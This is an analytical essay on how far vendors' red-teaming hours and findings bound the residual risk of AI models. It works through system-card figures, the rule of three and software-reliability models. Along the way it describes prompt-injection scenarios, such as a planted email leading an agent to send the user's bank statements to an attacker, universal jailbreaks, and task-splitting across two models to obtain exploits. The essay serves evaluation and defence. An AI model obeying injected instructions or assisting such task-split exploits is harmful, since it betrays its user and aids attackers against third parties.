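# What a vendor's red-teaming hours can and cannot tell outsiders about residual risk

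## What vendors report and what outsiders want to know

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, by hand or with programs, to find its failures before real attackers do. Companies that develop AI models red-team them before release, and some publish how much they did, measured in hours, testers, attempted attacks or computing time. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. They want to learn from these figures the residual risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm from attacks that remain in the released system with its safeguards on.

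Some vendor reports give much more detail than others about their red-teaming hours. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a page for the general public, reports "thousands of hours" of red teaming against prompt injection but no findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a more specific total of more than 5,000 hours by over 400 outside testers and experts, spread over several kinds of attack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of the chatbot that can operate a web browser and other tools for its user, reports some of the testers and hours together with what they found. Vendors continued to publish such figures in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports over 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no all-purpose way around the safeguards, and OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (time on the chips that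 run AI models) on an automated search for such methods in GPT-5.6.

### What the testers attack

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools, such as a browser or an email account, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools, and handle instructions that leave much unsaid.

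Agents read text that strangers wrote, so an attacker can hide instructions in it to make an agent act against its user. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to research apartments. One landlord has planted text in a listing to make the agent recommend that apartment whatever the user's criteria. In a worse case, the user asks an agent to handle overnight email, and one message leads it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

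A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is usually the user, and the people at risk are third parties, such as victims of a weapon the model helped to build. Many jailbreaks work only on a narrow set of requests, but a universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Anthropic describes it as letting a user work with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. In its account of biological weapons, OpenAI explains that it expects a person would have to question the model persistently over weeks or months to cause severe harm, and someone with that many questions cannot easily devise a new trick for each one.

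Skill at one kind of attack does not necessarily carry over to the other, so it matters that the 5,000 hours for GPT-5 cover both. They also include tests of whether the model helps to plan violence or build biological weapons, and OpenAI does not publish how the hours were divided. In a 2026 comparison, the technology news site VentureBeat listed the 5,000 hours beside other companies' prompt-injection results, where a quick reader could assume that all of them were spent on prompt injection.

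Most of these disclosures appear in system cards, the documents in which AI developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on what such cards should contain, calls the list of known weaknesses perhaps the most useful part for organisations that adopt a system. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of their 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23, so a vendor that publishes an hour count already discloses more than most.

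### The ChatGPT agent figures

The day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, VentureBeat reported that 16 security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test it and discovered seven universal exploits. But OpenAI describes three separate exercises by different people, and each of the three numbers comes from a different one, so they cannot be combined into a rate of roughly one universal exploit every six hours.

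The 16 testers came from OpenAI's network of outside red teamers and had doctorates in fields relevant to biosafety. They judged 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a look. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before release it either fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. It does not say how long the testers worked.

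FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did the 40 hours of red-teaming over two weeks. It found no universal jailbreak, but it did find three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker past some but not all layers of defence.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found the seven universal attacks over four rounds of attack and repair. Its testers began on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The testers could read OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of the AI monitors that screen conversations, which an ordinary attacker cannot. OpenAI patched all seven attacks but does not report how many hours the testing took.

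The card reports both hours and a finding only for FAR.AI, which found three partial breaks. Outsiders can't easily tell why UK AISI found so much more. Its inside knowledge surely helped, but it may also have worked longer, had more skilled attackers, or benefited from the weaker early safeguards.

All three exercises concerned biological risk. Prompt injection is arguably the more common danger for a product that reads web pages and email. OpenAI says that several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent this way in parallel with its own staff, but it does not report how many hours they spent or how many findings they made.

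### Effort and outcome

An effort measure describes what went into testing, such as hours, testers, attempts or GPU hours. An outcome measure describes what testing found, such as the share of attempts that succeeded or the time a tester needed for a first break. The GPT-5 card includes many of both, but it does not always give both for the same test.

| GPT-5 campaign | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
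| All campaigns | Over 5,000 hours, over 400 testers | No overall figure |
| Biological jailbreaks through the developer interface | About 380 hours, 19 testers | 46 reports, 3 of them practically useful to a weapons developer |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | Several partial vulnerabilities; one possible full bypass, with much poorer answers |
| Gray Swan's public attack platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful (0.98% of attempts) |
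| Prompt injection | Two outside groups, two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| Microsoft's red team | Over 70 experts, almost a million conversations | A judgement that GPT-5 is on par with or safer than o3 in most critical areas |
| UK AISI | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of them past every layer of defence |

Only two campaigns have both an hour count and findings of their own. Together they come to 460 hours, less than a tenth of the headline total even if all 460 fall within it. The most serious result in the table, a jailbreak past every layer, has no effort figure beside it, just as UK AISI's seven attacks on ChatGPT agent had none. (OpenAI was still patching the GPT-5 jailbreak when it published the card, and expected that anyone who built it in practice would have drawn enough flags for a ban.)

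Outcome measures need care too, because one campaign can fairly be described by very different figures, depending on what counts as a success. OpenAI divides the 380 hours by 46 reports and gets about 8.2 hours per jailbreak report. Counting only the three reports with specific and actionable content raises the figure to about 127 hours. OpenAI adds that its generation monitor, a separate AI model that checks answers before the user sees them, would have blocked those three, so by the strictest standard the 380 hours produced no successes.

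The choice of test matters as much. On OpenAI's standard set of prohibited requests, ChatGPT agent gave a safe answer every time in six of eight categories, and OpenAI wrote that this test no longer gave a useful signal. On a harder set modelled on real conversations, it answered safely 80.3% of the time in the threatening harassment category. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models, also reported that the newest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests.

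Prompt-injection scores vary in the same way. ChatGPT agent resisted 99.5% of attacks in a set of synthetic web pages, but only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data for the attacker. Both numbers describe the model alone. The product also has monitors and asks the user to confirm certain actions, so its failure rate on the data-fetching attacks may be well below 33%, but the card doesn't include that figure.

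Even so, an outcome measure is about whether attacks work, which is the relevant question. Outsiders can use an hour count to judge that only if they also make assumptions about who the testers were, what they tried and what they found.

### Residual risk, exactly

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". That definition is sound but too loose to calculate with. A more exact definition for AI products is the chance of a successful attack, and the harm it does, for a given release, population of attackers and period.

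Each qualifier can change the figure. Developers patch safeguards after release, so a figure for one version may not hold for the next. Organised criminals may succeed where bored teenagers fail, and the chance that somebody succeeds grows with the time they have.

In the simplest case, the expected harm over the period is n × p × h, where n is the number of attempts attackers make, p is the share that succeed, and h is the average harm per successful attempt. Red teaming before release mainly helps estimate p, and only for the attacks the testers thought of. It cannot measure n, which depends on people who have not yet seen the product, and h depends largely on what the customer connects to the product.

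In a hypothetical example, testers try 1,000 prompt injections on each of two agents, and 10 succeed on each, a success rate of 1%. One agent browses public apartment listings without logging in and can only make recommendations. The other reads and sends its user's email and can open bank statements.

Suppose each agent encounters 100 hostile texts a year and fails at the tested rate of 1%. Each will then be successfully attacked once a year on average, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But a successful attack might cost the apartment hunter $50 through a worse choice of flat, and the mail user $5,000. The mail user's expected yearly loss is therefore a hundred times larger, although the two agents have identical test records.

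A change in attackers can make the same difference, even if the agent's permissions stay the same. If a company treasurer uses the mail agent and criminals target them with 1,000 messages a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises to ten and the expected loss to $50,000. If the criminals also know tricks that the testers did not, the actual success rate is higher than 1%.

The success of an attack can depend heavily on the setting in which a model is used. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful prompt injection in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen interface with extended reasoning and safeguards on, the attack had succeeded at least once by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection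 on a significant scale, but expected them to put serious time and resources into it. If that forecast is right, a product's residual risk can rise even if its test results stay the same.

Harm is harder to express as one number when the attack is a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking grades them on four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. A count that ignores these differences gives trivial and serious jailbreaks equal weight.

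Both companies acknowledge some residual risk. OpenAI says people may discover new universal jailbreaks after release, but argues that bans, quick repairs and the difficulty of finding jailbreaks keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult to find.

### Who has to decide

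Buyers, usually companies, decide whether to deploy a product and what it can access. They need success rates for a set-up like their own, and VentureBeat reports that procurement teams have begun to ask vendors for them. Individual users make a smaller version of this choice each time they connect an account. OpenAI advises them to give an agent only the access a task requires, and to use its browser's logged-out mode for plain research. Following this advice lowers h whatever p is, so users can do so without judging how useful thousands of hours of testing are.

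Regulators decide whether a vendor may release a model and keep it available. In June 2026 the US government used its export control powers to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and has since made Fable 5 available again worldwide. A regulator has to consider the worst thing the most capable attacker in the whole population could do, which an average over testers can easily hide. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require disclosure in a set form.

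To decide whether to cover a risk and at what premium, an insurer needs to know the expected loss and whether many customers could suffer losses at once. Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a single attack on a shared model could bring claims from many policyholders in the same week. The insurer can learn very little about this shared risk from the number of hours spent testing any one product.

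Researchers deciding which defences to study and where to attack next need to know who attacked, with what access, and what counted as a break, as well as the totals. OpenAI withheld the details of its prompt-injection campaign against ChatGPT agent to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. That is a fair reason to keep the attacks private, but it hardly applies to the number of hours or findings.

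## What hours of testing without a break can show

An hour count is most informative when the vendor adds that the testers found nothing serious. Anthropic's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are an example. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the figure is an estimate for a public bug bounty (an offer to pay for reported failures), in which outsiders attacked a close copy of the model's safeguards against helping hackers. To get from there to "the residual risk is low", a reader needs five premises:

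1. The version tested is the version released.
2. The testers matched real attackers in skill, tools and access.
3. If an attack had succeeded, someone would have recognised and reported it.
4. The testers spread their hours over all the relevant kinds of attack.
5. The vendor did not pick the reported period because it was clean.

Even with all five, the hours bear only on how often attackers succeed, not on how much harm each success does.

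### The version and the testers

Participants in the public bounty spent all of the 1,000 hours attacking Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had fitted with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5. Both models used the same classifier, an AI system that blocks dangerous exchanges. Their probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, were different because each model needs its own. A separate, private contest did target Fable 5 and produced no jailbreak, but it drew 2,000 submissions, compared with about 100,000 for the public bounty.

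The safeguards also changed after release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an improved classifier within a month to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Fable 5's safeguards in July therefore differed even more from the ones that bounty participants had attacked.

Anthropic can reply that the new classifier blocks more than the old one, so the earlier result should still hold. This is convincing if the vendor only adds a filter to the existing ones, but less so if it retrains a filter, since retraining may loosen some decisions while tightening others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem in ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time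 without failure.

Pooled figures make it harder still to tell which version the testers attacked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a figure of "thousands of hours in total" for testing by government bodies, private organisations and the company's own teams in the weeks before launch, but doesn't separate the hours spent on early versions of the safeguards from those spent on the final version.

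Anthropic lists two restrictions on testers that limit its confidence. Participants in the bounty had no access through the developer interface, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic's own attack program could go back, and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic does not regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses.

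In other ways, the testers had an easier task than a criminal would. They could write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), use other AI models for help, and fail thousands of times without losing their accounts. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect and shut down real attacks. These are good reasons to worry less about casual attackers, but they apply less to a well-funded group that can open many accounts and work for months. Regulators probably care most about that kind of group.

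So an hour of testing in the bounty does not equal a fixed amount of time in the outside world. Littlewood and Strigini found that even for ordinary software, engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another, because they had no measure of how demanding an environment is.

### What counted as a break

Testers and vendors can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on the model and sent over 6,500 requests. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that its policy permitted what the model had done in all 11.

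In one of the eleven cases, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which users are allowed to ask for. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these ten attempts produced a working exploit, all with the help of a second, weaker AI model. The weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had supplied in three attempts, and wrote the component that aimed the attack at its target in the fourth.

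Anthropic argues that the weaker model did the critical work each time, and that it would expect such models to get comparable results alone. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the danger. But Anthropic reports no test of this expectation, although one would have been fairly easy to run. Real attackers can also combine two models. The 74 hours contain no breaks if one accepts the argument, and four if one doesn't, or one every 18 or 19 hours.

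Similar disputes have followed breaks reported after release. Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already public. Anthropic also classed the Amazon bypass as minor because every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, but the US government had thought the bypass serious enough to restrict the model.

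The vendor's definition may well be right in each of these cases. Anthropic has published its draft rules for grading jailbreaks, so outsiders can check a verdict against them, but only if the vendor describes the disputed cases, as Anthropic did for the 11 candidates. If a vendor reports only that it found "no universal jailbreak", outsiders can't see the findings it classified as something else.

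### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the share of possible kinds of attack that the testing tried. The bounty for Fable 5 set hacking tasks, so its clean result doesn't apply to biological weapons or prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't break down the hacking attempts by technique, and the breakdown could matter a lot. Suppose testers spent 900 of the 1,000 hours disguising the wording of requests and only 100 splitting a task across separate conversations. The product would then have been tested against the second technique for only 100 hours, despite the reported total of 1,000.

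Anthropic's best defense of its testing is that it did not rely on the bounty alone. The firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task. Another partner ran 30 public jailbreaks against single requests. Trajectory Labs spent about five days on one published method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and got some individual answers but no universal jailbreak. A bounty also gives participants a reason to look wherever they think the product is weak. With that much variety, the testers probably did not miss an obvious, well-known kind of attack, but the variety is less reassuring about methods nobody had thought of by June 2026.

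The last premise is about which hours the vendor chose to report. If a product breaks about once in every 200 hours of attack, and the vendor runs ten separate 200-hour campaigns, each campaign has a 37% chance of finding nothing. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten finds nothing, so the vendor can almost certainly publish a clean campaign.

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not do this. It counted the attempts as of June 5, four days before the release, while the bounty was still running. It also published less flattering results alongside that count, including a jailbreak for single questions that UK AISI developed within a few hours.

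A milder kind of selection is harder to avoid. A responsible vendor that finds a serious break will repair it, test again, and release the product only after a clean stretch of testing. This is the right policy, but it means that every product such a vendor releases has a clean final stretch, including those that passed by luck. To judge how much luck was involved, an outsider would need to know how many earlier stretches ended in a break.

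### The rule of three

Now suppose that all five premises are true. How low must the rate of successful attacks be, if testers found none?

It is easiest to start with separate trials. Let each trial have the same probability p of producing a break, and let no trial affect another. The chance that n trials all pass without a break is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually exclude the values of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value still allowed solves the equation

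(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the probability of an event after n trials without one.

The rule is well known in medicine. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss the example of a contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject to make X-ray images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, but its true rate could still be 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve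 times the old agent's rate.

Hours of testing require a slightly different model from trials, because an hour does not have a single yes-or-no result. The constant-rate model assumes that breaks occur at random, at a steady average of λ per hour, regardless of what has happened before. The chance of no break in T hours is then e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, which is the same rule with hours in place of trials.

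If 1,000 hours of testing turn up no universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the rate of finding them is 0.003 per hour, or about one per 330 hours. Attackers who put in 10,000 comparable hours after release could therefore find up to 30 on average. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and if about one in a million of them spent one working week attacking it, their time would add up to about 10,000 hours.

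The 30 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since the same test result is also compatible with a rate of zero. The 30 might also be the same trick, discovered separately by 30 people, which the vendor would presumably patch once it heard of it. But a single universal jailbreak may be enough for serious harm if the person who finds it keeps it secret.

The 95% confidence level is also a convention. A reader who wants 99% confidence has to allow for a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 220 hours. A product with a rate of one per 1,400 hours would pass the 1,000-hour test about half the time.

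The bound is higher for lesser breaks because the bounty found some. Anthropic reports two jailbreaks that each worked on one specific task. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, so the bound for such jailbreaks is about one per 160 hours.

All these figures depend on the constant-rate model, which treats 500 people working two hours each as equivalent to 25 people working a full week each, because both total 1,000 hours. But if a jailbreak takes 30 hours of continuous work to develop, nobody in the first group would find it, however large the group. Some evidence suggests that good jailbreaks do take this kind of work. After their first few hours, UK AISI's testers needed about two more days to extend their jailbreak to multi-step tasks, and it still worked only some of the time. If many bounty participants gave up after an evening, 1,000 clean hours are less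 reassuring than the formula implies.

### Hours and attempts

Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts in the same bounty. By the rule of three, the upper bound is then 3/100,000, or 0.003%, per attempt. This sounds much safer than one universal jailbreak per 330 hours, although both figures come from the same testing.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives a formula that connects the probability of failure per input to the failure rate per hour. If a program receives K inputs per hour and each causes a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − e^(−Ktp). The hourly rate is therefore K × p. In the bounty, K was about 100 attempts per hour, so the rate was 100 × 0.003% = 0.3% per hour, or about one failure per 330 hours.

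Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were thinking of flight computers, where the design of the machine fixes K at around ten inputs per second, but an attacker can choose K. If an attacker's program makes 10,000 attempts per hour, and each is as good as one by a bounty participant, the per-attempt bound allows a universal jailbreak every 3.3 hours. If the hours of human thought behind the attempts matter instead, the program's speed adds little and the bound stays at one per 330 hours. The right figure is probably somewhere between these two, but the bounty can't show where, because its participants were unable to automate their attacks in this way.

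The hourly bound is about how long people like the testers would have to work to find a break, so it is more useful for estimating what a given group of attackers might achieve in a month. The per-attempt bound is about the chance that the next submission succeeds, which is closer to what a vendor needs if it bans accounts after a few blocked requests.

The per-attempt bound also relies more heavily on the assumption that trials do not affect each other. A tester whose prompt fails will often change a few words and submit it again, and if the idea behind the prompt is hopeless, all its variants will fail together. Suppose the 100,000 attempts were variations on 500 distinct ideas. Counted by ideas, the upper bound is 3/500, so up to 0.6% of new ideas might work. That is 200 times the per-attempt figure. (Repeated attacks on the same target raise further problems of counting, which come up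 again with attack success rates.)

### The odds for the next thousand hours

The rule of three only gives the rates that would make a clean test surprising. Most outsiders would rather know how likely the product is to stay unbroken from now on. Littlewood and Strigini use the constant-rate model to answer this question for a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure.

Their method is Bayesian: it starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the result. They describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. These act roughly like a record of a failures in b hours that the observer already has in mind. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

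((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini use a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running another 1,000 without one.

By the same formula, a product that withstood 1,000 hours of attack has a 50% chance of withstanding 1,000 more comparable hours and a 9% chance of withstanding 10,000. The expected number of breaks in those 10,000 hours is ten, a better central estimate than the ceiling of 30.

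These odds depend on the prior. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible, including a break every minute. A vendor could fairly object that nobody who has seen its earlier models believes this. Suppose it claims that its experience is worth 9,000 clean hours, and sets b = 9,000. The chance of no break in the next 1,000 hours rises to 91%, and in the next 10,000 hours to 50%. But nine tenths of the evidence for these odds now comes from the vendor's own experience, which outsiders can't inspect, rather than from the published test.

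Winkler and colleagues show how large this effect can be when no events have occurred. In the contrast agent example, they take an analyst who expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one and thought a risk above 0.75% unlikely. After the 167 patients without a reaction, this analyst is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gave a limit of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues prefer the lower figure because it uses everything the analyst knows. They argue that priors meant to express ignorance are usually unrealistic in such cases, and they find that the common versions disagree with each other.

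The public record gives outsiders limited grounds for adopting a more favourable prior for AI safeguards. UK AISI found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks in models like its own. Few people in the field seem to believe that the true rate is zero. It is reasonable to think that stronger safeguards have lowered the rate, but the test was supposed to find out by how much.

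### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Rearranging the rule of three gives the number of clean hours a vendor needs to support a given claim with 95% confidence. The last column assumes that a full-time tester works 2,000 hours a year.

| Claim: no more than one break per | Clean hours needed | Full-time testers for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 15 |
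| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 1,500 |

The last row's rate of one break per million hours is a reasonable requirement. If 500 people around the world attacked a product full-time, they would spend a million hours on it in a year and would still find one break on average.

Butler and Finelli drew attention to this problem in aviation, where the requirements are far stricter. Suppose a flight computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers should expect to wait over a million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level, and add that the task gets harder if the failure probability changes over time. The failure probability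 of AI safeguards surely does change, since attackers learn from each other.

Prior beliefs cannot easily make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. They show that the engineer must already believe the odds are roughly even before the test begins, because a thousand hours of testing hardly changes that belief.

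Programs can attack a model day and night, as they did in the 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. They observed that the doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the procedure for checking results catches every failure. In AI red teaming, running the attacking program for longer doesn't show whether it resembles human attackers or whether the automatic grader recognises a successful jailbreak.

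Vendors can reply more convincingly that a product need not depend on a single safeguard that almost never fails. Anthropic combines its classifiers with monitoring and bans, and calls this defence in depth. Engineers in other industries do something similar. Littlewood and Strigini mention that, when they wrote, British nuclear guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants added separate safety mechanisms.

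How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If two layers each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. An attack strange enough to get past a classifier may also get past the monitor behind it, so the share of attacks that get past both could be much closer to one in 100.

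According to Littlewood and Strigini, the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. Nothing above implies that the limit is fixed, and they complained in 2011 that other writers had attributed that claim to them. In the table, the limit for human red teaming at current levels of effort is around one break every few hundred or few thousand hours.

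### Hours without findings

The discussion so far has assumed that the vendor reports both the hours and the result. Vendors often report only the hours, as OpenAI did when it told the public about "thousands of hours" of red teaming against prompt injection. Readers can't apply the rule of three to such a statement, because the multiplier of 3 is only for a test in which nothing happened. Other results require other multipliers, and readers who don't know the result can't tell which one to use.

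The next table lists possible findings from a vendor's 5,000 hours of testing, with the 95% upper bound for each under the constant-rate model.

| Breaks found in 5,000 hours | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | One per 1,700 hours |
| 1 | One per 1,050 hours |
| 10 | One per 290 hours |
| 100 | One per 42 hours |
| 1,000 | One per 4.7 hours |

A vendor in any of these rows can truthfully publish the sentence "we red-teamed the product for 5,000 hours". The sentence therefore supports no bound on residual risk, and changing the figure to 50,000 wouldn't help. Readers may reasonably suspect that a vendor with a clean result would have mentioned it, but they still can't tell whether the testers found one break or a thousand.

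Vendors often add that they fixed whatever the testers found. The fixes presumably made the product safer, but they also mean that testers spent most of the hours attacking versions that no longer exist. Only the hours since the last relevant change count towards a bound. If testers found their last serious break in hour 4,900 of 5,000 and the vendor repaired it at once, the released product has been tested for only 100 hours without a break. The bound is then one break per 33 hours, fifty times worse than a reader would calculate from 5,000 hours without a break.

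## What software security learned from counting tests and bugs

Restarting the clock after every repair is cautious, but it discards information. A team that spent 4,900 hours finding and fixing faults has presumably improved the product, and outsiders would like to know by how much. When testers find failures and programmers repair the causes, the program fails less often, which software engineers call reliability growth. Security researchers have studied the same process for vulnerabilities, the bugs that attackers can exploit. They had years of public records about individual products, which outsiders do not have for AI models.

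### Why reliability grows slowly

If a program has a single bug that causes one failure per 1,000 hours of testing on average, the chance that the bug goes unnoticed for t hours is e^(−t/1000). That is 37% after 1,000 hours and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000 hours. Testing would be very efficient if all programs were like this.

Large programs improve much more slowly. Adams, who reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, found that their failure rate fell only in proportion to 1/t. In 1999, Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained why. A large program has many bugs, and some cause failures far more often than others. If bug i causes Eᵢ failures per hour, the expected failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is

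E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt).

Testers have probably found any bug that causes failures much more often than once in t hours, so it no longer contributes. A bug that causes failures much less often is probably still there, but it hardly matters yet. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in t hours. As testing continues, rarer bugs take over this role, and the rate declines slowly instead of collapsing. Brady and colleagues prove that it can't exceed k/t for some constant k, and that in a large program it stays close to this limit:

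E ≈ k/t.

The average time between failures is therefore t/k. If k is 20, the program fails about every 50 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, and about every 500 hours after 10,000. To reach 10,000 hours between failures, testers would need to run it for 200,000 hours. Engineers had long accepted that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures, and Brady and colleagues show that this is the best case.

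The formula also gives the number of bugs found along the way. Between hour t₁ and hour t₂ testers find about k × ln(t₂/t₁), so each tenfold increase in testing finds another 2.3k. If a vendor disclosed how many breaks its testers found and repaired over a given period, outsiders could estimate k and so learn something from the hours before the last repair. For example, if testers found and repaired 23 breaks between hour 500 and hour 5,000, k would be about 10, and the product would now break about once in 500 hours.

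They would need strong assumptions, however. The program must have many bugs, and testers must run more tests than there are bugs but far fewer than there are possible inputs. The tests must come at random from a fixed pattern of use. Programmers must also find and remove the bug behind each failure without adding a new one. Brady and colleagues relax this last condition slightly. They find that a similar analysis works if each failure leads to the removal of only 0.85 bugs on average. They add that developers can rerun automated tests after every change to quickly catch new bugs in the parts already tested.

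The formula also works for serious bugs alone, if there are enough of them for statistical analysis. Universal jailbreaks may be too few, since a whole campaign may find only a handful.

Real testers also concentrate on what they know rather than choosing tests at random. If a team spends 1,000 hours on one tenth of a uniform program, that tenth becomes as reliable as 10,000 hours of random testing would have made it. The team then measures ten times as long between failures as if it had spread its effort, but the other nine tenths are as bad as before. Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience, the next tester often finds several important bugs quickly. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 within a few hours fits this pattern, although its testers may have been better than the others.

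Brady and colleagues conclude that testers' measurements give almost no information about how a program will behave for customers who use it differently. They also advise companies to have different people test in parallel rather than one after another, because each will then find bugs more often. By this reasoning, 5,000 hours split among several independent teams are worth more than the same number from a single team.

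### A small attacker against a large defender

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used a simpler model to compare an attacker with a defender. He imagined a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and benefits from ten million hours of testing a year.

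With a million bugs, one turns up every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the million. Since all the bugs are equally hard to find and the two men search independently, the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would follow from 100 million hours a year. The corrected figures make his point more strongly.)

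The next table continues the contest, assuming that the army closes each bug as soon as Brian finds it.

| Years of searching | Share of all bugs Brian has found | Working bugs Paddy has, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 300 | 95% | 15 |

Brian, the defender, spends 10,000 times as many hours looking for bugs as Paddy, the attacker. Paddy can still get in after three centuries because he needs only one bug that Brian has missed.

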